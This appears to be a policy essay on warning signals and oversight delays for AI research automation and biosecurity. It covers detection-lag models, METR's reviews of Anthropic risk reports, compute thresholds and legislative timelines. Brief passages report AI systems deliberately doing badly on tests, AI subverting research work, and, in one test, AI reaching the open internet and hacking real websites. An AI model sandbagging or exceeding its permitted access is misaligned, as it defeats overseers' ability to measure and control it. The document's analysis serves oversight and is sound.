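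| Orders for synthetic DNA | The companies that make it | Late, once a design exists | Ordinary biology | The supplier doesn't check orders |
| Automated-laboratory capacity | Equipment makers and laboratory operators | A year or more | Drug discovery | A project rents existing capacity |
| Specialised equipment and materials | Manufacturers and export officials | Months or years | Other research | A substitute becomes available |

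Since every signal has a harmless explanation, a single one rarely justifies drastic action. Suppose 1 in 100 projects of some kind is dangerous, and a signal appears in 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the others. Seeing the signal triples the odds of danger, raising the probability from 1% to about 3%. That is still below the 5% threshold for acting in the earlier example, but a second signal of the same strength would raise the probability above it, to about 8%.

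That calculation requires the two signals to be independent, and often they won't be. A company that decides to build a product for accountants will hire accountants, collect spreadsheets and move chips to the project. An observer would count three signals that all come from one decision.

Some dangerous research needs few scarce inputs. Finding a weakness in encryption, for example, requires no DNA or laboratory, so an oversight body can monitor little besides computer chips, and the project may not need many of those.

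### How a company divides its chips

An AI company uses its chips to serve customers, train new models, and run AI research agents and experiments. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing how much computing power goes to experiments designed mainly by people with how much goes to those designed mainly by AI. A rise in the AI share would show that managers trusted the agents' research taste.

Only the company knows exactly how it divides its computing power, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, think outsiders could start by estimating the division from public sources. The company can also publish it, as Anthropic did with a snapshot in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

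These figures could help with a problem that the pace of research can't settle, which is how far labour can replace experiment compute. Under the production function used earlier, a company that divides its research budget efficiently spends this share of it on experiment compute:

s = (1 − a)K^p / (aL^p + (1 − a)K^p)

As before, L is research labour, K is experiment compute, a is the weight on labour, and p measures how easily one can replace the other. If labour is a poor replacement for compute, cheap AI labour makes each experiment more valuable, and the company spends a growing share of its budget on experiments. With a at 0.5 and K fixed at 1, the model gives these results:

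| | p = −1 | p = −0.2 | p near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace with twice the labour | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Compute's share of spending | 67% | 53% | 50% |
| Pace with ten times the labour | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Compute's share of spending | 91% | 61% | 50% |

When labour has only doubled, the three paces are within about 6% of one another, and nobody could tell them apart. But in the harshest case, compute's share of the budget is already 67% instead of 50%. The milder cap, at p = −0.2, takes longer to show up. With ten times the labour, it puts compute's share 11 percentage points above 50%, which an auditor with good accounts might detect.

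The accounts would have to separate the chips that run AI researchers from the chips that run their experiments. Chan and colleagues also propose tracking capital's share of research spending, but that share would probably rise in every case as spending shifted from salaries to chips. Real companies sign long contracts and can't always buy the chips they want, so their budgets will only roughly follow the formula.

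Secrecy is the more immediate obstacle, as Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment showed. Competitors would most want the figures that best explain why research is speeding up.

### Mass data collection as a tripwire

In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) wanted regulators to find AI systems that act like agents, plan far ahead and understand how to gain influence. Testing for these traits is intrusive and expensive, so they proposed testing only systems that showed outward signs of high capability. These signs included computing power, hardware, energy use, training time, and the amount and type of data.

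One proposal is to look more closely at any project that gathers a very large volume of training data. Regulators who monitored crowdsourcing campaigns and the harvesting of people's online activity might discover such a project early. They wouldn't have to inspect everything. Matteucci and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can't examine every spent fuel rod and relies on random sampling and remote surveillance.

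Some data projects would be hard to miss. Forethought's idea is to record 1,000 people in each job, so covering a hundred jobs would require 100,000 people with head cameras. Other data projects would look like customer service. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with farmers in Iowa as part of a collaboration with the tractor maker John Deere. Toner and colleagues cite this arrangement as a way to get the data AI needs for a particular real-world task. A company whose customers already work inside its software may not need to recruit anyone to record.

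The tripwire is least reliable for the systems that would spread fastest. In Cotra's illustration, an AI lawyer might need ten million real examples of legal work, or only 10,000 if skills from video games carried over. A tripwire set at a million examples would catch the first system when its developer had collected a tenth of the data, but it would never catch the second, whose developer could move on to the next profession almost at once. Toner and colleagues recommend trying to measure whether sample efficiency improves as AI research becomes more automated. If it does, regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would catch more ordinary products.

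### Biosecurity data levels

Monitoring data works better when the data are rare and expensive to produce. Some data about viruses are, because finding out how a genetic change affects a virus's behaviour takes laboratory work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting new pathogen data into five levels, with stricter access at each one.

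| Level | What AI could learn from the data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with logs of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or escape detection | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe illness or resist treatment | Approval for each use |
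| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than the known forms | Screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would work in secure computing environments. They would bring their code to the data, and only checked results could leave.

The proposal depends on scarce data making a difference to what AI can do, and some early evidence suggests that it does. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain viral data, and both models did worse on related tasks. Some of the researchers behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, and it got better at predicting their sequences. That experiment also shows that leaving data out of a model gives limited protection if anyone can download both the model and the missing data. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, made this point to Axios in *AI's big biosecurity blind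 spot*, which reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the proposal.

Researchers would have to classify a dataset before collecting it. A committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the most worrying experiments would go to a new, independent Pathogen Data Board. Officials would therefore hear about a project before its data existed. Later, they could look for unusual downloads or plant decoy records that no legitimate user should need.

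Suppose a team takes six months to collect data, three months to train a model and six months to make and test what the model designs. An official who learns of the project at classification has 15 months' warning. That falls to nine months if the official learns of it when the team publishes its data, and to six or fewer if the first sign is a DNA order. A legislature that needs 16 months to act would be too late in every case. A committee that can already refuse access and takes a month to decide would have 14 months to spare if it learned of the project at classification. The data levels are useful mainly because the people who receive the signal also control the data.

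The rules would cover only new data, so a team that can manage with existing data would skip the first stage and never have to notify anyone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce. If AI can infer a virus's behaviour from abundant data, the more specialised data are no longer a bottleneck and the levels would need revising. The framework would also have to apply in every country with major biological laboratories, because data cross borders easily.

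### Orders, machines and materials

An order for synthetic DNA is a late warning, because someone already has a design by then. But the supplier can respond almost immediately by refusing to fill it. Bloomfield and colleagues note that suppliers already flag sensitive orders for human review. A few days of warning may be enough if every supplier checks, but one that doesn't could fill an order the others refused.

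Automated-laboratory capacity gives much earlier but less specific warning. A large new facility suggests that experiments in general will soon take less time, and an oversight body could shorten its time estimates accordingly. The body would learn little about who will use the facility or for what. As capacity grows, a dangerous project also becomes easier to hide among thousands of routine orders.

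The ideal signal is something that a dangerous project can't do without and almost nobody else wants. Chips are a poor match because everyone in AI wants them, but specialised materials can be more informative. Anyone trying to make a mirror bacterium would need many mirror-image molecules, and few other projects would need the same combination in large amounts. Drug researchers use some of these molecules, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, so a small order would mean very little.

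### Canaries

Some of the things that hold research back aren't for sale, such as an idea nobody has had yet. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a way to look for early signs of progress on these. They named the signs after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. The method has three steps:

1. Ask experts what currently prevents AI from reaching some important outcome, and turn each limitation into a milestone.
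2. Have experts draw a causal map, with an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first makes progress on the second possible.
3. Pick out the milestones that lead to many others, or that block the only route to an important one. These are the canaries.

Cremer and Whittlestone tried the method on AI that matches an average adult at the thinking required for economically relevant work. They took the limitations from interviews with 25 experts in fields from computer science to neuroscience. They then drew the map by themselves, so the example leaves out the group discussion that the method relies on. They found three candidate canaries: the ability to separate an input into distinct, reusable concepts, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as someone's intentions.

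Five years later, the map has a mixed record. Cremer and Whittlestone guessed that separating inputs into concepts would underlie both grammar and mathematical reasoning. AI systems now write fluently and solve open problems in mathematics, but nobody reported when they passed the earlier milestone, because nobody had a test for it. The abilities it was supposed to lead to were easier to observe than the milestone itself. Flexible memory has held up better as a warning sign. In January 2026, Toner and colleagues still listed learning new facts and skills on the fly as something AI lacked and would probably need before it could automate most AI research.

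The method assumes that some time will pass between a canary and what it warns of. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that one breakthrough could quickly lead to many others, and they suggest adding estimates of timing to the maps. Faster research makes these estimates more important, since a map drawn when two milestones were two years apart is out of date if AI can get from one to the other in six months. Cremer and Whittlestone also worry that a good map of the capabilities AI lacks would be a useful plan for anyone trying to build them.

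Given the uncertainty, they would rather watch too many milestones than too few. That is sensible as long as the milestones are only monitored. If reaching a canary milestone automatically triggered restrictions, a low bar for choosing milestones would produce many false alarms.

### What companies could report

For AI research itself, most of the useful signals are inside a few companies. In their workshop report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner and colleagues consider three kinds of company information especially valuable: the size and difficulty of the tasks that staff hand to AI, measurements of how fast research is progressing, and researchers' own impressions. They also suggest tracking the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells.

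Chan and colleagues, several of whom work at GovAI, pay more attention to whether people can still oversee the research. They propose that companies record how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, what permissions it has, and any incidents in which it subverts the work. They find the metrics most useful in combination. For example, it would be worse for AI to make more of the important decisions while staff found more defects in its work than for either to happen alone. GovAI's September paper lists similar metrics and proposes requiring companies to report them.

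In its November primer, the UK's AI Security Institute distinguished more simply between carrying out research and setting its direction, which people still did. Both other lists include ways to tell when this changes. Chan and colleagues would look for AI use in high-stakes decisions. Toner and colleagues put strategy and leadership at the top of a ladder of research skills, above coding, running experiments and having ideas. They warn that evidence of progress on the highest rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation. In the meantime, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to climb from one rung to the next.

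The proposals differ more over how to get the information. GovAI wants auditors working inside the companies. Some CSET workshop participants with government experience thought companies were already fairly willing to share information informally, and that a strict legal duty could backfire by giving company lawyers more control over what is shared. A list written into law could also go out of date. One compromise, found in both camps, is to give governments the sensitive details in confidence and the public something more general.

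A company that shares information informally can stop whenever the news is bad. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It has published measurements of how much research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how computing power is used. This goes further than the law requires. According to Toner and colleagues, neither California's AI transparency law nor the EU's code of practice did much to reveal how far companies had automated their research.

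### Why better data may not end the argument

Toner and colleagues favour collecting all this information but warn that it may not settle how fast AI will progress. They describe four ways that automation could develop:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next.
- **Fizzle:** AI does a growing share, but the resulting discoveries are too small to keep progress accelerating.
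- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, and the ones it can't do hold back the rest. The name comes from a rule about computer performance.
- **Expanding pie:** AI takes over existing tasks, while further progress keeps creating new ones that only people can do.

Anthropic reported a sharp rise in the research work AI does with little supervision, which is consistent with all four. Someone who expects an explosion will see this trend as the start. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to limit progress will reply that companies automate the tidy, easily checked tasks first, so rapid progress on those only brings the next obstacle closer. If no obstacle has appeared, there may not be one, or research may not have reached it yet.

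Two indicators should be more useful than another measurement of the overall pace, because the rival views make different predictions about them before their predictions about the pace diverge. A record of how researchers' jobs change could distinguish an expanding pie from Amdahl's law, since new kinds of human work would keep appearing only if the pie is expanding. The division of spending between labour and experiments could show whether compute is becoming the main constraint. It would help if people wrote down those predictions in advance, as Narayanan did in 2025.

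### How the training-compute threshold went out of date

For several years, the signal lawmakers relied on most was training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It was useful because only a few companies could afford the largest training runs, and a company knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. A US executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and California adopted the same figure in its 2025 transparency law, SB 53. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the most powerful models, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws.

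Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the state of the art, were trained with less than 10^26 operations.

Whether a model falls below a legal threshold depends on which computing the law counts. California counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial changes by the developer. The EU's AI Act also counts the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Its threshold is lower, at 10^25 floating-point operations, and it presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses systemic risk.

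Anthropic's figure appears to be close to California's measure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes the company's clarification that the figure includes training done after the initial stage. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. A company with even one model above California's threshold still counts as a frontier developer, but important duties, such as publishing a transparency report at release, apply only to the models above it. Many of the Claude models below California's threshold could still exceed the EU's, which is ten times lower.

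In a reply to the post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. So the threshold may still cover the very largest models, but it no longer separates the models that advance the state of the art from the rest.

This was always likely to happen to a fixed threshold, because better algorithms get the same result from less computing. If efficiency doubles every 15 months, as it once did for image recognition, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need about 1.7 × 10^25 by December 2026. If it doubles every six months, the figure is about 1.2 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold. Lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about 50 months of efficiency gains at the slower rate and 20 at the faster one, but it also covers many harmless models in the meantime.

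AI research automation makes this worse. California's count leaves out the experiments that led to the better algorithms. A company could double its experiment compute, find a much more efficient way to train, and end up with a model that is more capable but appears less dangerous by the legal measure, because its final run used fewer operations.

In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws were based on the assumption that capability came from larger initial training runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting models reason for longer. California passed its law eight months later. The law does provide for a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year, starting in 2027.

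backslashN raises a concern about proposed international agreements that would monitor every large group of chips but let better algorithms spread freely, on the theory that nobody outside the monitored sites could make dangerous use of them. If a leading model takes fewer operations to build than expected, a smaller, unmonitored group of chips may be enough. Large clusters would still matter for running millions of AI researchers or serving customers, so they would be worth monitoring, but inspectors couldn't assume that an unmonitored site was harmless.

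One possible replacement is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when companies use more computing power, so a limit based on it wouldn't go out of date in the same way. But pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, where companies teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its models much better at AI research.

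## How late oversight bodies learn of a capability

Even a perfect measure of capability gives no warning until someone outside the company sees the result and believes it. Staff may use a new model for months before anyone else knows it exists. Somebody then has to test it, work out what the results mean and tell an outsider. Each step adds to the detection delay, and several cases from 2026 show roughly how long they take.

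### From internal use to public knowledge

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company used Model 2, as it calls the system, for its own work and had no plans to release it. Anthropic made the disclosure in its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page assessment of the dangers its models pose.

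An outsider who saw only Model 2's score on AECI, Anthropic's composite of benchmark results, would have thought it a small improvement over Mythos 5. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the difference was 1.5 points, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well AI could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

The assessment covered events up to 15 July and appeared 30 days later. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months. If it finished a model the day after a cut-off date, and neither released it nor mentioned it elsewhere, the public could wait up to seven months to hear of it. At an acceleration factor of 2, research would make as much progress in those seven months as it made in 14 at the old pace.

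Companies can also be slow to notice problems in their own systems. Mowshowitz notes that during one of Anthropic's own tests, AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a retrospective review, which it began after a security failure at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a lapse that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and became public in August. These were failures of safeguards rather than new capabilities, but an oversight body that relies on a company's monitoring will face similar delays.

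Outside testers usually get little time before a release. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1. It ran a few tests, including an open-ended research task, but relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called its assessment preliminary. It also has too few staff to test everything, and warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all.

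More thorough reviews take much longer. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out more than two months after the public report, even though the reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and used only the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was also published about two months after its assessment period ended.

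The table gives the durations, and METR did all the outside work in it.

| Step | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Testing Claude Mythos 5.1 before release | Length of access | 10 business days |
| Writing the August risk report | Cut-off date to publication | 30 |
| Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report | First non-public documents to final text | 52 |
| Assessing agents at four companies | End of assessment period to publication | 64 |
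| Reviewing the August report on misalignment | Publication of the report to publication of the review | 67 |
| Investigating research acceleration at Anthropic | Start of access to publication | 85 |

Some of these steps overlap. For the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days passed before the public could read an outside assessment of how far those models had automated AI research. If the acceleration factor is 2, that delay of 3.7 months covers 7.4 months of progress at the old pace.

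This delay would matter less if companies held new models back from research until someone had examined them. At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that if a new model advances the state of the art, the company will wait 14 days before using it to improve future models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Fourteen days include ten working days, enough for a preliminary assessment like METR's but not for any of the fuller reviews. Most of those could be completed in 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, describes 14 days as inadequate almost beyond words.

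### A model of late detection

Testers with full access to an AI system can still miss a capability, because their tests may not cover it. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale, y, and assume that testers can rank their tests along it. The tests' sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which they detect danger at level y. The testers' estimate of the system's danger, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test detects danger.

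Bova and colleagues also assume that no test gives a false alarm. If the system's true level is y_t, the estimate can therefore be too low but never too high. The probability that it is no higher than some level x is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y_t.

The bias is the average estimate minus the true level, E[ŷ] − y_t. When the tests have constant sensitivity k, the estimate soon settles at about 1/k below the true level, so doubling the sensitivity halves the gap.

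An oversight body will often care more about whether a system has crossed a particular threshold, y*. With constant sensitivity, the probability that the testers have noticed is

1 − exp(−k(y_t − y*)).

The detection lag is the time between a system crossing a capability threshold and an oversight body detecting that it has. The chance of detection is zero at the moment of crossing and rises as the system moves further past the threshold.

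In their illustrations, danger runs from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, and the threshold is 5. They compare good tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. They then suppose that nobody has had the resources to build tests for the highest dangers, so that sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results:

| Tests | Sensitivity up to level 6 | Sensitivity above level 6 | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag when detected (steps) |
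|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good throughout | 2 | 2 | Almost 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak throughout | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.5 |
| Good, then very few | 2 | 0.1 | 9% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak, then very few | 0.5 | 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |

In the bottom row, the weak tests miss the system with probability exp(−0.5), or 61%, while it climbs from level 5 to level 6. The few remaining tests miss it with probability exp(−0.4), or 67%, while it climbs from level 6 to level 10. The chance that both miss it is therefore 41%. The average lag is shorter than in the second row only because the testers now entirely miss many crossings that they would have caught late.

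Testers can shorten the lag by making their tests more sensitive just above the threshold, or by lowering the threshold so that more tests lie above it to catch the crossing. In this model, if testers put nearly all their effort into extreme dangers and tests work well only above level 6, the lag grows by about one step and nobody sees the system approaching. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

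The model measures the lag in units of AI progress, so faster research shortens it in calendar time only if test-building also speeds up. Suppose one level of danger takes six months at the old pace and the tests have a sensitivity of 2. On average, the system is three months of old-pace progress beyond the threshold when the testers catch it. At an acceleration factor of 2, covering that distance takes a month and a half. But a team that builds tests at a fixed rate will have half as many for each level of danger, so sensitivity falls to 1, the lag returns to three calendar months, and the system gets twice as far past the threshold. If reporting then takes 113 days, as in the Anthropic case, the detection delay is 6.7 months, slightly more than the six months allowed for the legislature in the earlier examples.

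The model assumes no false alarms, which makes its account of what happens after a detection optimistic. Real warnings can be wrong, and Bova and colleagues list motivated reasoning among the obstacles to good testing. People facing a deadline dismiss a warning as a false positive and then work to justify dismissing it. They also mention that AI systems may deliberately do badly on tests, which would lower the tests' sensitivity at the levels where it matters most.

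### Why the tests are running out

METR is already short of hard tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Staff give AI models a large set of tasks, rate each task by how long it takes people, and find the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. In METR's first results, from March 2025, this length doubled about every seven months, and more recently it has doubled about every four. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. If a model completes nearly all of them, its horizon is beyond eight hours, but METR cannot tell from these tasks how far beyond. In March, Cotra predicted in *I underestimated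 AI capabilities again* that METR might struggle to build software tasks long enough to remain useful through the year.

Testing AI on longer tasks requires people to spend longer on the same tasks for comparison. If METR wanted three people to try each of 50 eight-hour tasks, they would need 1,200 hours in total. If the length of task AI can handle doubles every four months, tasks that are equally challenging for AI would take people 64 hours each after a year, and the total would be 9,600 hours. After two years it would be 76,800 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work. People can work in parallel, but each 512-hour attempt would still take about 13 weeks at normal hours. Once tasks exceed roughly 700 hours, a single attempt takes longer than the four-month doubling time, so the comparison would be out of date by the time it was finished.

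METR has responded by adding tasks whose length it estimates, some far longer than the originals. Estimating saves time but adds another source of error to a measure whose errors were already large. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on LessWrong, criticizes the measure for failing to clearly separate GPT-4, from March 2023, from Claude Sonnet 3.5, which came out 15 months later and was obviously better. If a horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in each direction and doubles every four months, an observer can place a model on the trend only to within four months either way. The long-run trend can still be reliable, but an oversight body can't use this measure to tell whether progress sped up last quarter.

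METR also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are reassuring about what AI can do now, but when every attempt fails, the score doesn't show how close the next model is to succeeding. Experts also have to mark the work, so testers can't easily repeat the exercise every few weeks.

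### Sixteen employees and a survey

Anthropic had run into the same problem by February 2026. Its models scored too well on most of its autonomy tests for the results to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, contains a detailed critique.

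The most important survey question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. An oversight body that would act on a 1 in 20 chance of danger could not tell from that answer whether to act.

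Five of the 16 participants first gave answers that implied a higher chance. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and later reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It was concerned that following up only the worrying answers can bias a survey towards reassurance, as can telling participants at the start that the survey is meant to rule a capability in or out. METR also doubted that employees could accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because developers in its own trial had judged it badly.

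Anthropic had tried to show that AI could not fully automate research, and inferred that the risk was low. METR's more fundamental objection was that research might already be going dangerously fast if AI carried out all the engineering and experiments, even with people still choosing the direction.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's original report. It was persuaded by outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months of public use without any credible report of it automating a field of research. A record of public use takes months to accumulate, and a model like Model 2 will never have one because only Anthropic's staff can use it.

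### A threshold of two

The version of Anthropic's early-warning threshold that took effect in July is met when the pace of progress doubles and AI is a plausible cause. Because the threshold is based on pace, it covers the partial automation that METR had said the February argument missed.

In August the company told the public that it had not reached that factor, though its private report was less firm. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its private central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". On 5 November METR published its verdict that the risk was low but the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. These two findings are consistent, because an early warning is supposed to come before the risk becomes high.

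Cotra matched METR's findings on the pace and on AI's share of it to the threshold's two conditions, and judged that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The condition on AI's role is easy to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause. The wording also covers a pace that the company expects, so a company that tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold has arguably come close to meeting it just by making that statement.

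Anthropic's answer is defensible. The threshold uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and METR's reference period may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 20% faster, METR's estimate of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic may also have been comparing the pace only with how fast the work would go without AI, which is how Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August claim. On METR's guess at AI's share, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, so "not yet by a factor of 2" would be true even with overall progress almost twice as fast. Staff disagreed about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring had probably contributed the most.

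Anthropic has also been more open than it had to be. It gave METR the private report and let it publish a disagreement. Outsiders know that the public version was more confident only because METR saw the private one. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had warned that AI able to build its own successor "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as a way to avoid helping competitors. That is a serious argument, since a faster rival would also shorten everyone's warning. But METR wrote that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR also never tried the unreleased models, having neither requested nor received access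 to them.

### When a developer judges its own threshold

The Anthropic case can be explained without assuming bad faith. The threshold is an exact number, but the measurements are imprecise, and the company decides what to do when they fall on both sides of it. Much then depends on who has the burden of proof.

Suppose a company must act once it can no longer rule out a factor of 2. If its interval is as wide as METR's, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8 around a central estimate of 1.9, it would have to act when the central estimate reached about 1.4. If it may wait until it has confirmed a factor of 2, the central estimate has to reach about 2.5. If the factor doubles every year, the second point comes almost 11 months after the first. If it doubles every six months, the gap is still more than five months, which is longer than all the reviewing and publishing took in the Anthropic case. A rule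 that states the burden of proof would therefore remove more delay than a faster review could.

A developer can also rewrite the threshold. By the time of the August report, Anthropic had changed its thresholds for both AI research and biological weapons, and the new biological threshold depends only on whether AI can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz finds the AI research wording acceptable but expects any leading company whose model crosses a threshold harmlessly to move the threshold or find a reason to ignore the crossing. Mowshowitz also expects companies to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made good release decisions so far. An outside body can rely on the companies' judgement only if it can check it. The trust that helps govern Anthropic had the power to request an external review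 of the August report but had not used it when the report came out.

A lower threshold would leave more time for all these delays. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed treating AI as dangerous once it triples the pace of software progress relative to 2020–23. The warning would come at double the pace, and the company would then pause unless it had strong protective measures, such as security good enough to keep out a hostile government.

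Forethought's warning would come earlier than Anthropic's, although both are set at a doubling of the pace of progress. Forethought counts only progress in software, while Anthropic counts overall progress, which also depends on training compute. Cotra calculates that overall progress doubles only when algorithms improve two and a half to three times as fast. Anthropic's early warning would therefore come at about the level that Forethought considers dangerous in itself. The comparison is rough because the two use different baselines and Forethought includes some software gains that Cotra's calculation may leave out.

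Forethought's main test adds its own delay because it requires three years' worth of progress within 18 months, so that a lucky streak doesn't trigger it. If the pace of software progress had doubled overnight in October 2025, the test would not have triggered until April 2027. Where AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would accept one year's worth of progress in six months, and the warning would have come in April 2026.

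Neither version helps much if progress speeds up suddenly. Forethought therefore adds a second warning sign, based on how many research tasks AI can do without help, and wants companies to measure software progress every two months. If the acceleration factor doubles every six months, it rises from 2 to 3 in three and a half months. The public waited slightly longer than that, from 15 July to 5 November, to learn that Anthropic might have reached a factor of 2.

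## How long governments and companies take to act

After an official believes a warning, they still have to get a measure into force. The legislature in the earlier examples took ten months to do this, and real governments have usually taken longer.

### From proposal to binding rule

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The Parliament and the member states added the chapter during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) explains that companies' duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

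| Measure | First proposal | Binding effect | Months | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2025 | 51 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | Signed in December 2025, not yet in effect |
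| US guidelines on recombinant DNA | July 1974 | June 1976 | 23 | In force, with many amendments |

The AI Act will now take full effect only in 2028, under a package of amendments that the Parliament adopted in June 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendments gave Brussels more time without fixing the law.

California looks much faster because its legislature had a head start. The same state senator had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor vetoed it that September. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months, so all three American cases took just under two years. At an acceleration factor of 2, a capability that was 24 months away at the old pace would arrive about 10 months before a rule on that timeline took effect.

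These figures understate how long governments take to act, because they leave out the time spent writing the first proposal. A binding law may also do little to restrain research. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't give the state power to stop a dangerous project.

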